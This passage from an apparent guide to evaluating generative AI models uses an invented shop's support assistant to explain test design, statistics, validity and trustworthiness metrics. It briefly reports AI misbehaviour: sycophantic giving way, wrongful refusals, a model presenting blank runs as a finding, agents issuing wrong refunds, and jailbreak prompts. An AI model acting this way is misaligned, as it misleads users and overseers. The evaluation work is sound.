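# Designing experiments to evaluate generative AI models before and after release

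## What is tested, and at what stages

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing material, and companies build products on them, such as chat assistants and coding tools. Evaluating a model means giving it inputs, scoring its outputs, and inferring from the scores how it would do on untried inputs. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this inference makes every evaluation an experiment. Miller criticised work on evaluations for largely ignoring what other sciences know about planning experiments and analysing the results.

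The experiment usually serves a decision. Take an online shop with a support assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and returns, and that can look up an order or start a refund. The assistant runs on model A, the current model. A supplier now offers model B, the candidate, and the shop has to decide whether to switch. (Both the shop and its numbers are inventions.)

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

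A programmer who tests the shop's checkout can write down the right answer in advance. For example, a $40 basket with a 10% discount must cost $36. The checkout passes or fails, and the result will stay the same unless someone changes the code. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, this kind of test assumes that the same input gives the same output and that one run is enough for a verdict. Neither assumption holds for the support assistant.

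A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same request always produces the same text.

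In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different responses to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The engineers traced the variation to how busy the server was. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. When the engineers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed,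 all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the better of two fixed versions took 42 seconds, compared with the usual 26.

This part of the variation can be fixed, but rarely by a company that rents its model from a supplier. Lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can shift the average score. Since one failure may be noise and one success may be luck, the company has to measure how often the model passes a test instead of checking whether it passed once.

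It is also hard to define a pass. If a customer asks whether she can return headphones she has already opened, dozens of replies would serve her equally well, but a test that compares the assistant's reply with a stored text would fail nearly all of them. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) lists this open-ended range of valid outputs among the main differences from traditional software. Even a test that checks results can be too narrow. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a flight-booking test that the company's Opus 4.5 model failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better solution. Someone therefore has to judge the output, either a person or a second language model (a "model judge"), and both can make mistakes.

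The assistant also has to handle a wider range of inputs than the checkout, which accepts baskets and discount codes. Customers can type anything, including questions about nut allergies and complaints that switch language halfway through. Testers of ordinary software can often use one case to predict how similar cases will behave. Such predictions are less reliable for the assistant because AI systems have uneven abilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. A good score on hard questions about warranty law is therefore weak evidence that the assistant can answer easy questions about delivery dates. One standard test also cannot cover every product. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency,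 leaves each organisation to assemble an assessment suited to its own system and goals.

### The model and the system around it

Customers use a system, which consists of a model and its instructions, tools, settings and surrounding software. For example, ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has built on models such as GPT-5. The shop's system includes a page of written instructions, a search tool for the returns policy and a connection to the order database. Replacing model A with model B leaves these unchanged, but the staff wrote the instructions while watching how A responded, and B may respond differently.

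*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends evaluating the system as a whole, because results for a bare model would not represent how it performs with its tools. The paper also notes that tools make a score harder to interpret. If the assistant gives the right returns deadline, that may be because the model read well or because the search tool gave it the right paragraph. In *Eval-driven development*, an account of practice at the travel company Airbnb, Girme, Miller and colleagues note that a single interaction can chain retrieval, reasoning, tool calls and writing, and that each can fail on its own. They conclude that a team should test the full pipeline and also check the steps inside it separately. That seems right for the shop, which can base its decision on the full test and use the separate checks to find faults.

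A model's behaviour can depend on the system around it. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that outputs changed with how users reached the model and whether it had web search, in ways that accuracy scores alone did not capture. The paper therefore recommends testing the interface people actually use as well as the API, the connection through which other software calls the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, says in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that two suppliers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing.

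*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes an experiment to measure how much a model's surroundings contribute. The model stays fixed, and only the way it conducts the conversation varies. One version answers at once, another asks clarifying questions first, and a third presents a plan and waits for approval. If tests of the model alone were sufficient, all the versions should perform about equally well. The paper's audit suggests that they may differ substantially in how they deal with users. The scores that B's developer publishes are therefore little more than a reason for the shop to try B.

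### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The shop's assistant may be able to find the refund rules and apply them, yet still tend to promise refunds to customers who sound angry, and a more capable model might do the same.

The choice of score can blur the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. Suppose the assistant handles a certain refund request correctly 75% of the time, and each try is independent. If it gets three tries and needs at least one success, it passes 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). If all three must succeed, it passes 42% of the time (0.75³). The first score shows whether the assistant is capable of the task. The second is closer to what customers will experience, and Anthropic recommends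 it for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

Propensities also have a different mathematical shape, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, work out. The usual model of a capability comes from the theory of school examinations:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency, on the other hand, can be too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two such curves:

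P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the result so that the peak, midway between the limits, equals 1. One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that takes too much risk chooses the $500 option and one that takes too little chooses the $10, so both do worse on average than if they had chosen the $30 option.

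The researchers tested the method on six families of models, which they pushed towards one extreme or the other. Tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on different tasks, and combining tendencies with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The conditions were favourable because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves and kept the questions easy so that ability would not affect the results. Estimating a tendency that nobody induced, in a product where the tasks vary in difficulty, is bound to be harder.

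A tester who wants to learn what B can do may reasonably rewrite the instructions until B performs at its best, which evaluators call elicitation. But to learn what B tends to do in the shop, the tester has to leave everything as customers will find it.

### From development to monitoring

An offline test uses stored or specially written test cases, called items, such as a customer's question or the opening of a conversation. No real customer receives the reply. A live experiment, also called an A/B test, compares versions by randomly assigning them to real users.

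Anthropic compares the strengths and weaknesses of automated offline tests and live experiments. A team can run offline tests on every change, over thousands of items, without affecting users, but the tests give false confidence if the items don't resemble real use. A live experiment measures what users actually do, but it takes days or weeks, needs enough traffic, and shows less about why a metric changed. Most of the stages below exist because neither kind of test is adequate alone.

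| Stage | What the team does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | Runs a small set of items after each change to the instructions, tools or model | Whether the change fixed its target or caused a regression, a loss of quality somewhere else |
| Offline test of the candidate | Gives A and B the same larger set of items and scores the replies | How often each meets the written criteria on items of that kind |
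| Forecast from past conversations | Replays the start of real conversations and lets B write the next reply | Roughly how often B would misbehave if customers went on writing as they did recently |
| Study with recruited users | Asks people who have agreed to take part to do set tasks with the system | Whether people do the tasks better with it, and where they go wrong |
| Small live experiment | Gives B to a small, randomly chosen share of customers | How B changes what real customers do, compared with A over the same days |
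| Staged rollout | Raises B's share in steps, with a check before each increase | Whether the results hold up at scale, and some faults too rare for the small experiment |
| Monitoring | Goes on sampling and scoring conversations after everyone has B | When quality slips because customers, policies or the system have changed |

The stages are ordered by how much they expose customers to the candidate. Early stages put no customer at risk, so a bad candidate should fail there. Later stages try customers' patience, so they are used for questions that only customers can answer. In the live experiment, the shop would track whether problems get solved, along with guardrail metrics, which B need not improve but must not worsen by more than a set amount.

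Forecasting from past conversations is the newest of these ideas. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as a way to learn how a model is likely to behave in real use, in addition to what it can do. The method's weakness is that the past conversations took place with the old model. If customers find that the new model can handle harder requests, they may start making requests that don't appear in those conversations.

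Real sequences differ from the table. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence the company used for ChatGPT at the time. It began with offline evaluations, hands-on sessions with in-house experts and safety evaluations. The company then ran a live experiment on a small number of users before the rollout, which included monitoring and the option of going back to the earlier version. The sequence described does not include studies with recruited users. A company replacing one text model with another might skip them too, since they are useful mainly for testing whether people do a task better with the system than with whatever they used before.

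The stages are also less linear than they look in a table. Girme and colleagues turn failures found during monitoring, the last stage, into new tests for the first. Similarly, once a system reliably passes items that used to be difficult, Anthropic moves them into the set it uses to check for regressions.

### A pass rate and its margin of error

Nearly all these stages produce averages, and an average from a limited number of items is only an estimate. Suppose the shop tests the assistant, running on model A, on 1,000 items, and it passes 820. If each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, the mean score is 820/1,000, or 82%.

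Another 1,000 items of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value that sampling alone would produce. To calculate it, start with how widely the individual scores spread around their mean. Each of the 820 passes lies 0.18 above the mean and each of the 180 failures lies 0.82 below it. The average of the squared distances is

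(820 × 0.18² + 180 × 0.82²) / 1,000 = 0.1476

and its square root, 0.384, is the standard deviation. Dividing that by the square root of the number of items, about 31.6, gives a standard error of 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. For scores of 0 and 1 there is a shortcut, where p is the pass rate and n the number of items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000) = 0.012

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it, here from 79.6% to 84.4%. The 95% means that if the shop repeatedly drew a fresh 1,000 items and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true pass rate. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. With 250 items and the same pass rate, it would be 2.4 points, twice what it is with 1,000.

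The formula assumes, as Miller states, that the items are independent random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two questions that people often confuse: how well a model does on this fixed set of items, and how well it would do on the wider population of items like them. For the first question, the simple formula gives an interval that is too wide, because it allows for chance in selecting the items even though the set is fixed. The shop cares about the second, since future customers will write new questions, and the formula is valid for that purpose.

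The interval is valid only for the population that the items came from. If support staff made up all 1,000 questions, the interval from 79.6% to 84.4% applies only to questions that support staff would think of. The interval also doesn't account for faulty scoring. If a model judge accepts every politely worded wrong answer, a larger test will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

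## Turning a release decision into measures of quality and trust

The shop's 82% is only as informative as its definition of a pass. Its managers are also asking a broader question: would the assistant be trustworthy enough on model B to justify switching? No test can answer that directly. Someone has to translate the question into things a tester can count, preferably before anyone has seen how B scores. A written plan for the test has seven entries:

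1. The decision. The shop will either move all customers to B or stay with A.
2. The comparison. The shop compares B with A inside the same system, with the same instructions and tools.
3. The population of uses. The result should hold for all written conversations with customers about orders and returns, including angry and confused ones.
4. The construct, which is the quality the shop wants to know about. Here it is trustworthiness.
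5. The operational definition, which describes the construct in terms of things a checker can observe. It should be precise enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually reach the same verdict.
6. The metric, which is the calculation that turns the verdicts into a number.
7. The result that would change the decision, such as the smallest improvement worth the trouble of switching. If no plausible result would change the decision, the test isn't worth running.

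The plan has to come before the scores because the more metrics there are, the more likely it is that at least one will favor a model by chance. Suppose B is no better or worse than A, and the shop compares them on 12 unrelated metrics, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A manager who likes B could then justify switching by citing whichever metric favored it. If the plan names the deciding metric in advance, the shop can still use the other 11 to choose what to investigate next, but not to decide whether to switch.

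### Reading conversations before writing definitions

The operational definition is the hardest entry to write without examples. *AI Evals*, a guide by two instructors who have taught the subject to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, advises teams to read real conversations before writing detailed criteria. Someone who knows the customers well reads traces, which are full records of conversations, including the searches and tool calls customers never see. For each trace, the reader writes a free-form note on whatever went wrong. Beginners should concentrate on the first fault in each trace, since an early error often causes later ones. The reader then groups similar notes and counts the faults in each group.

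The guide suggests a pool of about 100 varied traces. The reader should read at least 30 without help before asking a language model to find similar faults in the rest, because early suggestions from the model can bias the reader's judgement. The reader can stop once new traces reveal no new kinds of fault.

Criteria written in advance tend to change during this reading, which the guide calls "criteria drift". For example, a support assistant may pass refund requests to a human exactly as the policy requires, and only the transcripts show how much this frustrates customers. The notes should also cover problems that aren't the model's fault, such as when the assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but can't provide the tracking link because it has no way to fetch it.

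Suppose the shop's head of support reads 100 of A's conversations, chosen to be varied and to include many complaints, and notes 31 faults. In 11, the assistant promised money that the policy doesn't allow. In eight, it refused a customer something she was entitled to, and in seven, it dropped a correct answer when the customer objected. The other five were various problems such as missing tracking links. These groups help define what to measure, but they give poor estimates of how often each fault occurs because of how the conversations were chosen.

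Reading also misses rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1% of conversations has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in 100 randomly chosen ones. For rare but serious faults, such as showing one customer another's address, the shop has to write the definition from its policies and legal duties instead of waiting for an example.

The shop can learn its criteria from conversations and still fix them before seeing the comparison data, provided it keeps the two sets of conversations separate. It can read A's past conversations, along with a trial batch of B's replies in case B has faults that A never had, and then fix the definitions. It compares A and B on items it did not use to write those definitions. If a new kind of fault turns up during the comparison, the shop reports it and adds it to the next plan.

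Published tests show how concretely quality can be defined. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each piece of work with a paid professional's version, and the main score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, runs a benchmark of office tasks, including customer service, that checks the final state of company databases, not the steps the agent took.

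For the shop, a final-state check would show whether the right customer received the right refund, but not whether the assistant announced a cancellation before it had gone through. *AI Evals* uses this case as an example of something a product team should test. The shop's definition therefore has to cover both what the assistant did and what it told the customer.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

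A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the quality it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers measure things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. If the shop counted polite replies and called the result trustworthiness, its test would have little construct validity, however many conversations it scored.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well published benchmarks do on this point. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that many developers use to compare models.) They started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed these down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended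 its conclusions. Nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere:

| What the reviewers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality being measured | 78.2% of papers gave one, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Complete real-world tasks | Fewer than 10% used them |
| Choice of items | 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were readily available |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% used them to compare results |
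| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% offered some |

The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. Still, the shortfalls are too large for coding errors to explain, and they are a good reason to read a benchmark's questions before assuming it measures what its name suggests.

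Bean and colleagues describe two common ways a test can fail to measure the intended quality. First, it may cover only part of that quality. The AIME, a school mathematics competition that many developers use as a test, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Second, a test may also measure a skill it wasn't meant to. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) required answers in a set format, which can be difficult for a model, so a low score might reflect trouble with the format instead of the subject. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and reading through the failures to find their causes.

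The shop can check its own measure in a similar way. Experienced staff could read 100 conversations without seeing the scores and mark the ones they would be unhappy to have sent. If the measure is valid, its scores should match their judgments fairly well, which psychologists call convergent validity. The measure should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it is largely unrelated to qualities it isn't meant to capture, such as reply length. If long replies pass far more often than short ones of equal accuracy, the scoring is rewarding length.

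### Whether the result holds outside the test

External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the items and conditions of the test. The research group Epoch AI gave an example in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top two places on its index, which combines many benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

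An index can also hide differences between the skills it combines. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the previous version of Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and the previous version of Fable scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. A company choosing a programming assistant by overall score would have picked the wrong model.

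Testing on real work doesn't remove the problem, because work differs between companies. In the same month as Epoch's comparison, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), with results on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. Neither comparison included the shop's returns desk, so the shop will learn more from a modest test on its own conversations than from either.

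Epoch's results also show how much a score depends on the metric. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which the previous versions of Astra and Fable led, each meeting an average of 65% of the written criteria in a task's rubric. Yet Epoch would have rejected every one of those pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had handed it in, so the share of tasks acceptable as delivered was zero. One model, for example, ran a pilot experiment with too little room for the answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then presented the blanks as a key finding about the models it was studying. A manager who wants to know how much checking the work will need should ask for the share of acceptable tasks.

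The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause harm on a large scale. Companies that sign it undertake to test for such risks with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result comes from the thing under study and not from a flaw in the set-up, and it is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same result. The tests must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the tools the model will have. The European Commission says that this part of the code is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that even they may show compliance with the law in other ways. The shop therefore has no duty under the code, though meeting the same requirements would improve its test.

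### Task success, once and repeatedly

The simplest measure of quality is task success, the share of attempts that meet the operational definition. Testers also have names for the two ways of scoring k attempts at the same task:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If a system succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

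pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average of its task scores. Averaging last matters, as we can see from two imaginary systems that both have a 90% success rate overall. The Wobbler has a 90% chance of succeeding at each attempt on every task, independently of its other attempts. The Specialist always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

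| | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wobbler | 90% | almost 100% | 43% (0.9⁸) |
| Specialist | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A single run of each task would not distinguish the Specialist from the Wobbler, but a shop would manage them very differently. The Specialist's failures are easy to locate. If it can't handle gift returns, the shop can send those requests to staff, but until then every customer returning a gift will get a bad answer. The Wobbler could fail on any question. If eight customers ask it the same one, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer, yet an engineer who tries the question once will probably get a correct answer.

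In practice, testers don't know p and have to estimate it from repeated runs. Simply raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a figure that is too high on average. A better method is to count groups of runs. Say the assistant makes ten attempts at a task and succeeds in eight. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing 0.8 would give 51%. In general, with c successes in n runs,

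pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The number of runs has to be at least k.

### Measures of trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a given purpose, while trust is an attitude of the people who use it. Customers may trust an assistant that confidently invents refund rules and distrust one that correctly tells them a deadline has passed. The shop therefore needs to measure trust and trustworthiness separately, and it needs several measures of trustworthiness because a system can fail in several ways.

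Factual support is the share of factual claims that an accepted source backs up, here the returns policy and the order record:

factual support = supported claims / claims checked

The percentage of claims that are supported can overstate how reliable replies are for customers. If 98% of claims are supported and a typical reply makes four claims, about 92% of replies contain no unsupported claims (0.98⁴, assuming errors are independent). The shop should report the percentage of replies in which every claim is supported, since one false claim can be enough to mislead a customer.

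Calibration is the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated system says it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. The Brier score, which testers use to assess stated confidence, is the average squared gap between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

A perfect Brier score is zero. Suppose three versions of an assistant each answer 80% of questions correctly. The first always reports 99% confidence and scores 0.20. The second always reports 80% and scores 0.16, which is better, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The third reports 95% on three-quarters of the questions and 35% on the rest, and these figures match its accuracy in each group. It scores 0.09. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and discrimination, the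 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is also a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a system gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence.

Consistency under rewording means that the assistant does equally well when customers phrase the same request differently, as with "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". One measure is the success rate on reworded requests divided by the rate on the originals, with 1 as the maximum. It helps to count changed verdicts as well, because the ratio can miss them. If the assistant passes 80 of 100 original requests and 80 of the reworded ones, the ratio is 1 even if the failures fall on entirely different requests and 40 verdicts have changed.

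The wrongful refusal rate is the share of requests allowed by the policy that the assistant declines. An assistant that agrees to everything would score perfectly, so testers should also measure how often it grants improper requests.

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy. A tester can measure it by asking a question neutrally, then having the customer object to the correct answer, and counting how often the assistant gives way:

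rate of giving way = correct answers abandoned after an objection / correct answers at first

The test should include cases where the customer's objection is right. Otherwise an assistant that never admits a mistake would get the best score.

Ordinary accuracy gives no credit for admitting ignorance. A wrong guess and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only help. To change that, a tester can award 1 point for a right answer, take away a penalty t for a wrong one, and give 0 for declining to answer. If the system has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − t(1 − p). That is above zero only when

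p > t/(1 + t)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when a model is more than 75% confident. Suppose model A answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 820 right and 180 wrong, while model B gets 790 right, gets 60 wrong and declines 150. A has the higher accuracy, 82% to 79%, but B has the higher score, with 790 − 180 = 610 points to A's 820 − 540 = 280.

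The penalty should reflect how much harm a mistake does, and declining may need a penalty too. If the assistant declines by handing the customer to staff, and each handover is as bad as losing 0.2 points, the threshold becomes (3 − 0.2)/(1 + 3), or 70%. Without that adjustment, the shop could favour a model that declines questions it would probably have answered correctly.

### How reliable agents are

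Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put several of these ideas into one framework. They took as their starting point fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers expect a system to behave steadily and to fail in limited and predictable ways. Their 12 metrics fall under four headings:

| Heading | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
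|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, actions taken and cost | Low across all models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success and separates successes from failures | Calibration improved in recent models, while the ability to pick out likely failures improved on only one of the two benchmarks |
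| Safety | How often agents break set rules, and how serious the violations are | Recent leading models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 general tasks such as web research. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes records. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed at random 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

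Accuracy improved much more than reliability over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make steady behaviour easier, which would be good news for the shop.

Their measure of steadiness in outcomes is simple. If p is a task's success rate over repeated runs, its consistency is

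(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half of them succeed. The Specialist would score 1. The Wobbler's true success rate of 90% corresponds to 0.64, although five runs per task would give about 0.71 on average, because small samples make a system look steadier than it is. A system that always fails also scores 1, so the metric means little without the success rate beside it.

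The safety score is one minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. If an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average, because good behaviour 99% of the time would mask a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat any worsening in safety as a separate constraint. Guardrail metrics are based on the same reasoning, and it seems right, because gains in speed or politeness should not excuse paying refunds into the wrong account.

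The evidence on customer service is limited. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the τ-bench results come from only the remaining 26. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error for customer-service tasks in general would be about 8 points (√(0.8 × 0.2/26)), and repeating the same 26 tasks can't make up for having so few. The study also used only one software set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to detect violations. Models released since mid-2026 may do better.

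Predictability was better for almost every agent on the corrected set of tasks than on the full set, which included the faulty ones. If an agent confidently solves a task but the answer key is wrong, the test records the agent as overconfident. The shop should therefore check its answer key before concluding that a model is overconfident.

The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which matters for the shop because its assistant starts refunds itself. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the standard should rise with an agent's independence. An assistant that drafts replies for staff to approve can be useful even if it fails unpredictably on one task in ten. By that standard, the shop's assistant needs to be more reliable, because no one checks its replies or refunds before they go out.

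### Whether users trust it for good reason

A company can ask customers how much they trust the assistant, but a high rating isn't necessarily good news. What the company should want is appropriate reliance, which means that users accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. This takes two rates:

- acceptance of correct advice = correct replies accepted / all correct replies
- rejection of wrong advice = wrong replies rejected / all wrong replies

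Suppose the assistant gives 820 correct replies and 180 wrong ones. Customers act on 780 of the correct replies (95%) and reject 45 of the wrong ones (25%). They accept 915 of the 1,000 replies overall, but these include 135 wrong replies, three-quarters of all the wrong ones. A warning under every message might lead customers to reject more wrong replies but also to accept fewer correct ones, so the shop has to look at both rates.

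These rates depend on the users as well as the system. A customer with the returns policy open in another window will catch errors that other customers miss. Controlled studies can measure reliance because the researcher knows which advice was wrong. Offline tests can't measure it because no customer receives the replies, and ordinary records of live conversations seldom show whether a customer believed what she read.

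### The shop's plan

To decide whether the assistant is trustworthy, the shop chooses one primary metric, on which B must be better, and three guardrails, on which B must not be much worse. If it just calculated every metric above, it would have no rule for the likely case in which B does better on some and worse on others. The guardrails come from the three large groups of faults that the head of support found.

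| Role | Metric | Model A | Required of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Correct resolution: the share of conversations in which the customer gets the outcome and information that the policy and order record require, without help from staff | 82% | At least 85% |
| Guardrail | Wrong money: the share of conversations in which the assistant promises or pays a sum that the policy doesn't allow | 2% | At most 2.5% |
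| Guardrail | Wrongful refusal: the share of permitted requests that it declines without offering a member of staff | 4% | At most 5% |
| Guardrail | Giving way: the share of correct answers that it abandons when a customer wrongly objects | 10% | At most 12% |

A handover to staff and a wrong promise of money both count against B on the primary metric, but only the wrong promise also counts against it on a guardrail. Guessing therefore does little to improve B's results, which was the purpose of the penalty for wrong answers.

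The limits are based on rough costs. The shop has 20,000 conversations a month, and each one the assistant fails to resolve costs about $6 in staff time. An improvement of three percentage points would prevent 600 of these failures and save $3,600 a month. Correcting a wrong promise of money costs about $15, so an increase of half a percentage point in those would add 100 cases and cost $1,500. The shop would still come out ahead if losses on the other two guardrails stayed below $2,100.

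The shop leaves some measures out of the release decision. Calibration can wait because the assistant never tells customers how confident it is. Robustness to rewording doesn't need its own guardrail if the test items include requests phrased in many different ways. The shop records pass^k to help its engineers find tasks on which the assistant succeeds only some of the time, and it measures customers' trust in a study with real people.

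Writing down the limits also shows that the planned test has too few items to check one of them. With 1,000 items and a fault rate of 2%, the standard error for each model is 0.44 percentage points, almost as large as the half-point loss the shop is willing to accept. The shop will need a larger set of items for that guardrail, drawn mainly from conversations in which money is at stake.

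## Choosing test inputs and running conditions

A test made up mainly of conversations about money is good for checking the wrong-money guardrail, but its simple average no longer describes the shop's customers as a whole. What a score means depends on how the items got into the test. The shop has five possible sources:

| Source of items | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of past conversations | How often the assistant succeeds across all conversations like those in the sampled period | Few examples of rare problems |
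| Sample with extra conversations of important or rare kinds | How often it succeeds with each kind, and overall after reweighting | The shop must know each kind's share of real use |
| Items written by experts | Whether it follows particular rules, including new ones that no customer has asked about | The experts choose the cases, so the pass rate says little about customers in general |
| Adversarial items, written to make the assistant fail | Whether it withstands those attacks | Gives no estimate of how often attacks occur, or of how a new one would fare |
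| Synthetic items, written by a language model | Whether it copes with the mix of products, problems and moods that the shop specified | Invented customers may be clearer and more polite than real ones |

*AI Evals* advises teams looking for faults to start with a random sample and, if it turns up few problems, move on to stress tests that deliberately probe the assistant's rules. The shop needs a mixture of sampled and written items from the start. A random sample suits its primary metric, but the guardrail on giving way needs written items because few customers in a random sample will wrongly object to a correct answer.

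Difficult test inputs help find weaknesses, but they can't show how often those weaknesses affect users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, includes tests built around conversations that the company's existing models had not handled well. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

Choosing items this way can also bias a comparison. Suppose A and B each fail 18% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If the shop builds a test from 100 conversations that A failed, B will pass about 82, and A will pass few or none. B will look far better even though the two are equally good. The same problem affects OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Attacker models wrote many of these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score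 lower than Astra.

### Reweighting an oversampled group

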